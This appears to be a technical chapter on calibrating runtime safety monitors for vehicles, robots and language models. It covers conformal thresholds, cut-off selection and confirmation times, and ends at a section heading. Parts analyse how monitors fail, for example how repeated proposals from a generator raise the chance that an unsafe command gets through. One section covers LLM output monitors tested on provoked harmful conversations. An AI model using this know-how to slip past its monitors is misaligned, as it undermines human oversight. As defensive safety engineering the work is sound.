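A monitor should protect the system from dangers its designers did not foresee, but engineers have to choose its cut-off using data they already have. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic experiment on how much this matters. They counted an image classifier's output as unsafe if it was wrong, whether or not the image was unusual.

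They built 24 monitors from three image collections, two network architectures and four scores. Two of the scores use the classifier's outputs: the highest class probability, and an "energy" value that combines the outputs for all classes. The other two check whether the network's internal activations are far from those seen in training. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time:

- three collections of images from classes the network had not learned;
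- three distortions, namely changed brightness, pixelation and blur;
- three adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make the network misclassify it.

For each monitor and threat, the researchers built four versions of the calibration set, the data used to choose the threshold: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with the target threat, ordinary images with the eight other threats, and ordinary images with all nine threats. This made 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 experiments. They tested every threshold on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the target threat.

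#### How F1 led to rejecting everything

The researchers first chose the cut-off with the highest F1, a popular measure that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects. In 116 of the 864 experiments, this cut-off rejected every test image, which in a vehicle would leave the fallback permanently in control.

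Dang and colleagues attribute this to calibration sets with very unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs. If a share q of the outputs is wrong, rejecting them all gives a precision of q, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). When 80% of the outputs are wrong, that F1 is 0.89, and a more selective cut-off may not beat it.

They tried two remedies. In the first, they repeated examples of the rarer kind until the numbers were roughly balanced, and then optimised F1. In the second, they optimised the g-mean, which is the square root of recall times specificity. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts, so rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero. Balanced F1 caught more errors, while the g-mean accepted more correct outputs.

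#### The answers to the two research questions

Dang and colleagues found that a monitor performed worse when its designers did not know the threat. Calibrating on ordinary images and examples of the target threat gave the best cut-offs overall. Knowing the threat no longer helped once the calibration set also contained the eight other threats, because their examples outnumbered the target's.

The second question was whether a collection of generic threats helps against an unknown one. Adding the other threats to ordinary images improved the results with balanced F1 but worsened them with the g-mean. Between the better versions of each approach, ordinary images with the g-mean achieved higher g-means in testing than generic threats with balanced F1, with no significant difference in F1. The researchers therefore recommend ordinary data and the g-mean when the threat is unknown. This combination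 also gave better F1 and g-mean results than the convention of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

One of their monitors shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. Its AUROC against an adversarial attack was 0.848 regardless of the cut-off. The last two columns apply the cost rule's assumptions to the published error rates and give the cost per 1,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99.

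| Calibration set and measure | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Cost if 1% are wrong | Cost if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, balanced F1 | 2.9% | 45.1% | 475 | 572 |
| Ordinary images, g-mean | 9.1% | 31.9% | 406 | 754 |
| With target threat, balanced F1 | 9.1% | 31.9% | 406 | 754 |
| With target threat, g-mean | 12.1% | 28.7% | 404 | 872 |
| With other threats, balanced F1 | 6.3% | 35.1% | 410 | 645 |
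| With other threats, g-mean | 38.7% | 15.7% | 539 | 2,065 |

If missing an error is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the cut-off with the best g-mean gives the lowest total loss when 1% of outputs are wrong, but a loss about 50% above the lowest when 5% are wrong. The g-mean treats the two error rates alike, which suits the 1% case because missing every error would then be as bad as rejecting every correct output. If errors are more common, the monitor should hand over more readily. The g-mean cut-off that Dang and colleagues recommend is therefore a sensible default when the loss from each kind of mistake is unknown, but engineers who can estimate these losses should minimise the total directly.

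#### Substitutes for unknown threats

Ordinary data can be enough to set a cut-off because it includes inputs that the network gets wrong. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) used misclassified ordinary images as substitutes for unfamiliar ones. With their learned confidence score, the average of the two error rates was 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with a cut-off tuned on real unfamiliar images. The substitute cut-off was also more cautious in every test. However, an accurate network provides few mistakes for setting the cut-off. If it is wrong once in 1,000 images, a calibration set of 10,000 contains only about ten errors.

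*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) confirms that results on known threats can be far too optimistic. It examined detectors whose scores had been fitted using examples of threats. On the ImageNet benchmark, one detector missed 4.98% of unfamiliar images when it had been fitted to the kinds of threat used in the test, but 35.32% when those kinds were new to it. On the smaller CIFAR-100 benchmark, the share missed rose from 26.20% to 79.84%. Engineers therefore have to keep test threats out of both the design of the score and the calibration set.

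Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, propose a way to get unfamiliar examples from the training data. They retrain the network several times, leaving out a different random selection of classes each time, and treat the omitted classes as unfamiliar. An optimiser then finds the detector settings that work best on average. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, this method beat tuning on random noise or adversarial images in 10 of 12 comparisons for each of the two detectors with the most settings. For simpler detectors, the benefit was smaller and less consistent.

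The method tunes a detector's internal settings to improve AUROC, so engineers still have to choose the final cut-off. They could use the omitted classes for this too, but the retrained networks' scores may be on a different scale from those of the network in the vehicle. Retraining large networks also takes a lot of compute.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting the cut-off

1. **Define an unsafe output and estimate the costs.** For the vehicle, an unsafe output could be a missed obstacle in its path. The cost of a false alarm should include the danger of braking suddenly in traffic.
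2. **Collect ordinary data from the intended conditions.** Use one part to choose the cut-off and another to test it. If a safety analysis has identified a specific threat, add examples of it, but do not add a mixture of unrelated threats.
3. **Keep at least one other known threat for testing.** Its results give a rough idea of how the monitor will handle a threat that nobody foresaw.
4. **Minimise the expected cost.** If the score is calibrated, apply the cost rule. Otherwise, choose the cut-off that minimises q × c_MD × (miss rate) + (1 − q) × c_FA × (false-alarm rate), where q is the share of unsafe outputs expected in operation. If the costs or q are unknown, use the g-mean. Avoid F1 on unbalanced data.
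5. **Plot both error rates near the chosen value.** If they change steeply, look for a score that separates safe and unsafe outputs more clearly.

The report should give both error rates at the chosen cut-off, separately for each threat and with the number of examples. It should also define each rate in words. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some researchers call unfamiliar inputs "positive" and others use the term for ordinary ones, so the same abbreviation can refer to different error rates.

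A false-alarm rate also needs a stated unit, such as per decision or per hour of driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms that predict when a driver will take back control from an automated system. A cut-off intended to give 5% false alarms produced them in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of longer windows. Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. The braking vehicle's monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision could cause up to 36 needless handovers an hour.

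Limiting false alarms to an acceptable number per hour can leave a monitor with little ability to detect danger. On *BATON* (2026), another benchmark for predicting driver takeovers, the best model caught only 28% of them when limited to one false alarm per hour.

Finally, the report should count late alarms as missed detections. On a wet road, the vehicle may need 25.4 m to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.5 s at 10 m/s. If the score crosses the cut-off only one second before the vehicle would reach the obstacle, the handover comes too late to prevent the collision.

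## Calibrate a switching threshold with a statistical guarantee

When a cut-off is chosen to minimise expected cost, its measured error rates are not guaranteed to hold for new cases. Split conformal prediction can provide a guarantee by turning a set of observed errors into a threshold that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability, whatever the network or the distribution of errors. It works for scores and for margins on physical measurements.

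### The recipe

Engineers first choose α, the share of new cases in which the threshold may fail.

1. Define an error score that is high when the monitor's estimate is dangerously optimistic.
2. Compute the score for each of the n cases in a calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new case brings the number of scores to 200. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 200. It therefore has at least a 190/200, or 95%, chance of being at or below the threshold.

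Scores computed on independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, provided that engineers fix how the score is defined before they see the calibration data. Engineers need at least 19 calibration cases for α = 0.05, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of cases, n. The guarantee still holds for a poor network, but the threshold is more conservative because the network's errors are larger.

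Suppose the braking vehicle's engineers did not know that the distance error is at most 1 m. They could make 199 independent test drives, take one reading from each, and score each reading by how far it exceeds the true distance. If the 190th smallest score is 0.8 m, the wet-road threshold becomes 25.4 + 0.8 = 26.2 m. This is 0.2 m less than the worst-case threshold, but up to 5% of new readings may exceed the true distance by more than 0.8 m.

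To limit missed detections, engineers can calibrate on unsafe cases alone. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this version for a monitor that rejects actions with high scores. For n unsafe actions and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 unsafe actions and α = 0.05, this is the 10th lowest score, and a new unsafe action scores below it with a probability of at most 5%. The rule does not limit false alarms because it uses no safe actions.

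### What the 95% covers

The 95% is an average over which cases end up in the calibration set and which new case the system meets. Once engineers have collected their 199 cases, the threshold's coverage, meaning the share of new cases it handles correctly, is fixed and may be above or below 95%. For continuous scores, coverage follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution across possible calibration sets, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With 1,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points.

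A particular set of 199 cases has about a 46% chance of giving less than 95% coverage. Engineers who find this risk too high can take a higher rank. The 195th smallest score covers at least 95% of new cases with about 97% confidence, so it would satisfy the nuclear rule of 95% probability at 95% confidence, whereas the 190th would not.

Whichever rank is chosen, the coverage figure is an average and does not apply to one vehicle on one day. Like a calibrated score, it can hide differences between situations. If a tenth of all drives take place in rain, a threshold that covers every dry drive and only half of the wet ones still has 95% coverage. Calibrating separately for rain gives an average over wet drives, which can also differ from one another.

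The guarantee also applies only to the score. If the distance error stays within 0.8 m but the brakes are weaker than assumed, the vehicle can still hit the obstacle.

### A learned safety value lowered by a calibrated amount

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies the recipe to a switching threshold. Its monitor uses a neural network's approximation of the Hamilton-Jacobi value, which is positive if the system can stay safe from a given state. The fallback is a learned controller trained together with this network, so it has no safety proof either. The paper derives the threshold from data, whereas monitors of this kind usually hand over when the value of the predicted next state falls to zero or to a small number the designer picks.

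They ran the system many times with a threshold of zero and picked one random state from each run, since states from the same run would not be independent. From each state, they simulated the fallback for up to 200 steps and calculated the safety value it achieved. The score is the learned value minus the achieved value, or zero if the learned value was lower. Conformal calibration turns these scores into a correction q. The monitor switches to the fallback when the learned value minus q is zero or less, so q becomes the trigger threshold.

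The test was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with ten state variables. A car had to pass a slower vehicle, avoid an oncoming one and stay on the road. The main controller was simple and hand-written, and it ignored both other vehicles. The researchers trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states. The table gives the results for α = 0.06, with 50 runs each.

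| Monitor | Correction q | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| None (main controller alone) | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, choosing again at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping the first choice | – | 6% |

The value is based on ten times the smallest clearance to another vehicle or the road's edge, so Network 2's correction corresponds to about 0.24 units of extra clearance on a road 2 units wide.

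The violation rate rises with q across all five networks, even though a larger correction makes the monitor hand over earlier, which should make the car safer. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that network 2's early handovers put its fallback in charge far from the other vehicles, in states that were rare in its training. Alternatively, network 2 and its fallback may have been worse than the others, since q measures how far the network overestimates what its fallback can do. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either way an unusually large q is a reason to examine the fallback before using it.

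Lowering α did not steadily reduce violations either. With 50 runs per setting, some of this variation is noise. The table has no results for the same networks with q = 0, so it shows that the filters helped but not how much of the benefit came from calibration.

The last two rows combine the networks. The main controller stays in control while at least one network's corrected value is positive. Otherwise, the fallback with the highest corrected value takes over. The combination performed nearly as well as the best single network, even though it included network 2. This is useful when engineers do not know in advance which network is best.

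#### Certifying the switched system

The 6% error rate applies to the safety value of one state, so it does not limit how often a whole run ends in a collision. The states may also no longer resemble the calibration data once the new threshold is in use. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second calibration. They fix the switching rule, run the complete system from N new random starting states, and count the runs k that fail. The probability that a new run is safe has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, with a mean of (N − k)/(N + 1).

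The five-network monitor that chose again at every step failed in 2 of its 50 runs. This gives a mean safety probability of 94% and, with 95% confidence, a lower bound of 88%. The published proof sets α after counting the failures, which the conformal theorem does not allow in general. The lower bound is still valid because it equals the standard exact confidence bound for a proportion.

The second calibration does not change the threshold, so it does not affect the data it relies on. But the result applies only to one threshold, one learned controller and one distribution of starting states. If engineers change any of them, they have to repeat the runs.

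### Calibrating the trigger for a robot arm

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated the trigger itself on a real robot arm. The arm holds an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it must not spill the rice. A learned controller proposes a short sequence of movements. The monitor simulates the sequence with a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how actions will change that state. If the highest predicted probability of a spill reaches the threshold ε, the fallback stops the arm.

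The camera cannot show whether the bottle is full, so the camera-only model's predictions were far too optimistic. In more than half of the sequences that caused a spill, the model had predicted a spill probability below 0.2. A designer who chose 0.2 as the threshold because it looked cautious would have missed most spills.

Kim and colleagues instead let the controller spill rice 50 times and recorded the predicted probability for the movements that caused each spill. With α = 0.12, the recipe selects the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. This gave ε = 0.02 for the camera-only model and ε = 0.24 for a model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They then tested each monitor on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

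| Model | Threshold ε | Full bottle: arm poured | Empty bottle: arm poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both monitors missed 14% of spills, close to the 12% target and well within the sampling error of 50 trials. Calibration brought the poor model and the good one to the same rate of missed detections. But a conformal threshold cannot improve a weak score, so the poor model raised more false alarms, stopping the arm for 82% of the harmless bottles, compared with 40% for the model with touch.

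### When the threshold changes the data

The guarantee assumes that the system will meet the same kinds of cases in operation as in calibration. Changing the switching threshold undermines this assumption because it changes when each controller drives and therefore which states the system visits. The braking vehicle's engineers might collect distance errors while the monitor switches at the dry-road threshold of 21.4 m, and then raise the threshold to 26.4 m for wet roads. The monitor would then switch 5 m farther from the obstacle, where the sensor may be less accurate, so the old errors provide little information about the new threshold.

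*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Instead of switching, its controller corrects each command just enough to satisfy a barrier condition, with a margin r for errors in the system model. But r is circular in the same way as a switching threshold, because it shapes the behaviour that produces the errors.

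In their example, a system is safe while its state x is at least 0. In the engineers' model, x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. A positive command therefore lowers x when the model predicts a rise. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so x increases and every run is safe. Calibrating the model error over these two-second runs at α = 0.1 gives r = 1.34. To allow for an error of this size, the controller now issues a command of at least 0.8, which should raise x according to the model but instead pushes it below 0 in every run.

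The calibrated margin made a system that was always safe unsafe in every case. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and a single test with a positive command would have exposed the error. More calibration runs would not have, because none would have included a positive command.

Milder forms of the problem are common. In *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control*, Taghieh and Park (2026) calibrated a margin for keeping a simulated power grid's frequency within 0.5 Hz of its normal value. Each score was the largest error in a run, relative to the error a network predicted from recent measurements. For a target of 95%, they used the 40th smallest of 41 scores, and the margin held in 38 of 42 test runs, or 90%. With so few runs, four or more failures would occur by chance 19% of the time even if the guarantee held. However, they collected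 the scores with the margin set to zero, and they acknowledge that the guarantee holds only approximately once the margin is active. In a separate test with a kind of event missing from the calibration data, the system certified four moments as safe that were each followed by a violation.

The rice experiment largely avoids the problem because its fallback ends the run. Until the first handover, the learned controller moves the arm exactly as it did during calibration, whatever the value of ε. Engineers can therefore design a score that stays valid when the threshold moves by making it depend only on what happens before the first handover, as long as the learned controller and its surroundings stay the same. Tabbara and colleagues' score lacks this property because it measures how well the fallback performs from the states in which it takes over.

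### Enlarging the threshold to cover the shift

Recalibrating with the new threshold in use produces yet another threshold, which changes the data again. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a version of its adaptive cruise control filter with margins that depended on a value calibrated on whole episodes, and 170 of 180 test runs were safe. Because these margins also changed how the car drove, the paper presents the result as an empirical check and not as a guarantee.

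Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by adding an allowance for the change. Suppose that moving the margin from r₀ to r can raise the error score of any run by at most κ|r − r₀|, where κ measures how sensitive the system is. If calibration with r₀ in use gives the conformal threshold q, the next margin is the smallest r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|.

For κ below 1, the solution is (q − κr₀)/(1 − κ) if q is at least r₀, and (q + κr₀)/(1 + κ) if q is smaller. With r₀ = 1.0, κ = 0.3 and q = 1.3, the next margin is 1.43. The 0.13 above q covers the additional error that the larger margin may cause. If q is 0.7, the margin falls only to 0.77, because a smaller margin could also increase the error.

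Engineers then collect new runs with the new margin and repeat the calculation, and the guarantee holds in each round. The method also uses a stricter rank than the basic recipe, so that the guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the calibration set actually collected. For 200 runs, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it uses the 198th smallest score. For α = 0.05 at the same confidence, its formula requires at least 600 runs.

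One experiment simulated a robot crossing a maze of 17 obstacles, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the twentieth round's results over 500 test runs.

| How the margin was set | Margin | Runs in which the error stayed within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round, no allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with the allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

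Only the method with the allowance met the target, and its margin was just 6% larger than the margin from a single calibration. But all three methods kept the robot safe, while 73.8% of runs without a margin ended in a collision. The experiment therefore confirms the problem with the guarantee but does not show that the allowance prevents accidents.

Covering the shift does not always require a larger margin. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying between columns, a large margin made the quadcopter stop abruptly in narrow passages, which increased the model error the margin was meant to absorb. The quadcopter got stuck with the margin from a single calibration, but the repeated updates settled on a value that let it through.

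κ is hard to find. Its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it quickly becomes too large to use. But if engineers underestimate κ, they lose the guarantee. The proof that the margins converge also requires κ to be below 1/3. The maze experiment met this condition with 0.3, but the pendulum and quadcopter experiments used 0.8 and 0.6.

The formula also assumes that commands change gradually with the state and with the margin. A runtime assurance switch breaks this assumption because the vehicle goes from acceleration to full braking in one step. The underlying theorem still applies if engineers can find another way to bound how much a new threshold could increase the error. For the braking vehicle, they could measure the distance error at every range from 15 to 40 m and use the largest, which would cover any threshold between those two values.

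Researchers have proposed other ways to handle the shift, with weaker or less practical guarantees. For example, engineers can reweight the calibration cases to match those the new system will meet. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a policy known to be safe, explains that this is rarely practical because the weights depend on how likely each case is before and after the change, and these probabilities are hard to obtain when a case has many variables.

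A monitor can also adjust its threshold during operation according to recent prediction errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does this for a switch to a learned fallback and reports safer behaviour than with fixed thresholds. Its guarantee limits the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe. A long safe period can keep this average low even if one unsafe action causes a crash. The guarantee also doesn't cover dangerous actions that the function classifies as safe.

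### A guarantee that survives a new learned controller

Retraining the learned controller also causes a shift, and a monitor that depends on calibration data from the old controller loses its guarantee. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when engineers can replace the controller without a new safety proof. The "generator" is whatever proposes commands, such as a learned controller or a language-model planner.

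A common mistake is to treat a monitor's error rate on a single command as its error rate over repeated attempts. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones, and the generator responds to each rejection with another proposal. If the tests are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the probability that the monitor accepts one within k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. This can happen even if the generator is not hostile. If the tests always err together, repeated attempts add no risk.

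Tabbara and colleagues' combination of five networks has a similar weakness. The main controller stays in charge if any one of the corrected values is positive, so a single overestimate can prevent a needed switch. Each bound has up to a 6% chance of failing, and if the five were independent, the chance of at least one failing would be up to 27%. The calibration of the individual networks does not account for this, although the certification of whole runs does.

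Wan and colleagues prove that the monitor has to control a different error. It should compute the whole set of commands it would accept, and the probability that this set contains any unsafe command must be small. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on accepted unsafe commands that holds for every generator, including one that knows the true state and looks for the monitor's mistakes. The generator must also have no way around the monitor, and the fallback needs its own safety case. The probability of a violation during a run is then at most

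Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the monitor's range of possible states. Σε is the sum of the probabilities that the monitor computes the acceptable set incorrectly, and η is the risk left over from the safety case for the fallback. If the computation is exact and involves no random sampling, Σε is zero. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state, not in the acceptance test.

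The braking vehicle's threshold already has this form. When the measured distance is above 26.4 m, the vehicle can recover from any acceleration up to 2 m/s², as long as the true distance is within 1 m of the reading. The threshold therefore stays valid for a new network, regardless of which accelerations within that limit it proposes or how often.

The 0.8 m margin from the 199 test drives is less robust because it describes the errors that occurred while one particular controller was driving. A new controller might approach obstacles at an angle from which the sensor performs worse. To extend the guarantee to a new controller, engineers would have to show that the error limit holds however the vehicle is driven, or calibrate again. The guarantee must also cover all measured quantities jointly, because thirteen independent quantities, each with a 95% interval, all lie within their intervals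 only 51% of the time.

#### What no calibration can fix

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for monitors with incomplete information, which applies when the same command is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. If a is the probability that the monitor accepts the command when it is unsafe, b is the probability that it rejects the command when it is safe, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the available data distinguish the two situations, then a + b + δ is at least 1. If the data look identical in both situations, δ is 0, and a monitor that accepts the command in 5% of unsafe cases must reject it in at least 95% of safe cases.

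The rice experiment fits this limit. The camera-only monitor poured from 14% of full bottles and refused 82% of empty ones, a sum of 96%. Adding the touch sensor lowered the sum to 54%, which is possible because a full bottle feels different from an empty one. Without that sensor, more calibration data could make the 2% threshold more precise, but the robot would still have to treat almost every bottle as full.

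## Set confirmation times and the conditions for handing control back

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per check gives the braking vehicle an average of 36 false handovers an hour if every false alarm causes one. If the checks are independent, there is a 45% chance of at least one false handover in the first minute. To average one an hour, engineers would need a rate of 1 in 36,000 per check, and they would need at least 35,999 calibration cases to set that threshold with the basic conformal recipe.

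### Several crossings in a row

The simplest way to reduce false handovers is to add a confirmation time. If the monitor requires three crossings in a row, it acts 0.2 s after the first one. If the checks are independent, the chance of three false crossings in a row is one in a billion, or one false handover in about 28,000 hours.

Real checks are rarely independent. The vehicle moves only 1 m between decisions, so glare that confuses the camera network in one image will probably still be there in the next. In the table, the overall rate of false crossings stays at 1 in 1,000 checks, while the chance that another follows the first varies. Each unbroken run of crossings long enough to trigger a handover counts as one handover.

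| Chance that another false crossing follows | False handovers per hour, one crossing needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent checks) | 36 | 0.036 | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

When a false crossing has a 90% chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row removes only about a fifth of the false handovers. Engineers should therefore measure how long false crossings last in recorded drives before relying on a confirmation time.

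Confirmation also requires a larger distance threshold. Waiting 0.2 s longer raises the total delay from 0.5 s to 0.7 s. In the worst case, the vehicle then travels 7.5 m and reaches 11.4 m/s before the brakes work, and on a wet road it needs another 21.7 m to stop. With 1 m for measurement error, the threshold rises from 26.4 m to about 30.2 m. At 15 m/s it rises from 51.4 m to 56.8 m. The monitor therefore intervenes earlier on every approach, so confirmation can add needless handovers as well as prevent them. For a distance threshold, confirmation is worthwhile only if the sensor sometimes produces gross errors, such as a reading of 5 m on an empty road, because the margin already covers ordinary noise.

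With a score, the wait can be longer than 0.2 s. Suppose the score crosses the cut-off in 90% of checks while the danger is real, independently of the other checks. The probability that it crosses in all of the first three checks is then only 73%, and a single miss restarts the count. A rule that requires three crossings in the last five checks can still trigger after a miss, but it also causes more false alarms.

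### Thresholds for a whole run

Engineers can instead account for repeated checks during calibration. They record complete drives, take the highest score from each, and apply the conformal procedure to these maxima. With α = 0.05, the score in a new drive has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing the threshold. Correlation between checks doesn't invalidate this bound because each drive counts as a single case. If each drive lasts half an hour, an average of at most one drive per ten hours of driving will have a false alarm. The new drives must also be similar in length to the recorded ones, since a longer drive has more chances to produce a high score.

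*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of calibration on robots that had learned from demonstrations to do tasks such as sorting blocks and folding a rope. The monitor uses two scores. One rises when the camera images differ from those in successful runs, and the other rises when the actions the network generates for one situation are scattered rather than clustered around a few options. The monitor sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Calibration used only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

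Both scores vary a lot during a normal run and are often lowest at the start, so a constant threshold that suits the later stages may miss early trouble. A time-varying threshold can follow the normal pattern. The table compares three ways to set the thresholds and gives detection times as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Threshold | False alarms in successful runs | Failures detected | Average detection time |
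|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the highest score in each run | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Time-varying, calibrated to hold for the whole run | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Time-varying, calibrated separately for each step | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Step-by-step calibration applies the chosen error rate to each step separately, so it gives no guarantee for the whole run. It also found the most failures and found them soonest, which may justify using it where a false alarm has minor consequences. The other two thresholds have a whole-run guarantee, but their false-alarm rates exceeded the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that the tests included unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover. Ten calibration runs are also too few for any target below 9% under the basic recipe, however many steps each run contains.

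The length of the window also mattered. When Römer and colleagues based the alarm on single steps, the monitor flagged most successful runs as failures and detected failures only slightly sooner. Adding up all the scores since the start could improve accuracy but made detection much slower. Failed runs last longer, so their totals eventually stand out simply because they include more steps.

### Evidence that accumulates without a time limit

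Whole-run calibration requires runs of limited length. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitors that may operate indefinitely, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state whose expected change per step must stay below a stated limit. It is the counterpart of a Lyapunov function for systems with random disturbances. Engineers prove on a model that the limit holds, and the monitor uses imaginary bets to test whether the real system behaves differently.

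1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1.
3. It converts the observed change in the certificate into a score W. This score is never below −1, and its expected value is at most zero while the certificate holds.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ.

While the certificate holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, by Ville's inequality. The observations do not have to be independent, because the condition is on the expected next score given everything observed so far.

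In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a robot climbing towards a target will slip backwards in a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is 1 at the modelled slip rate. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip in half of its steps, the wealth grows by about 10% per step and typically reaches 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%, after about 32 steps.

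The theorem does not limit how long it can take to detect a real violation, and an alarm means only that the model is probably wrong. The braking vehicle could use such a test to detect that its brakes are weaker than assumed, but it would still need the distance threshold to decide when to brake.

### One threshold for a whole generated text

Repeated checks cause the same problem for language models, because a monitor can score an answer many times while the model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set one threshold λ for the whole sequence. After each step, a second model called the verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below λ. The alarm can stop generation or send the output to a stronger verifier or a person. A safe sequence causes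 a false alarm if any of its estimates falls below λ.

The researchers calibrated λ in two ways. Conformal risk control takes the highest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target ε, where k is the number of false alarms among n safe calibration sequences. With 199 sequences and a target of 5%, λ may cause at most nine false alarms. Like the basic recipe, this limits the false-alarm rate only on average across calibration sets. The second method computes an upper confidence bound on the rate and takes the highest λ that keeps the bound within the target. It limits the rate, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration set actually collected, but leads to a lower λ and therefore more missed detections.

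One experiment monitored step-by-step solutions to math problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Another used conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful replies, and a third used single exchanges with harmful content. The comparison method, e-valuator, trains a separate model for each step and accumulates evidence much as the betting scheme does.

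Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within their targets. They flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than e-valuator did. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% for Mistral-7B. Its guarantee relies on Ville's inequality, which requires the true distributions of the scores, but e-valuator has to estimate them from data, which probably explains the excess.

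The speed advantage is less certain than it looks because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay over only the unsafe sequences a monitor caught. A monitor that misses difficult cases can therefore appear faster. On the provoked conversations, a version of e-valuator caught more unsafe sequences than the single thresholds did.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the calibration. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful single exchanges, but with a general-purpose one they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. Replacing the verifier with Mistral-7B's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm target of about 30%.

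The same calibration can limit missed detections if engineers run it on unsafe sequences and take the lowest λ that meets the target. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this caused many false alarms. The guarantee also counts an alarm at the last step as a detection, which may be acceptable for text that nobody has read yet, but not for the braking vehicle.

### A stricter condition for the return

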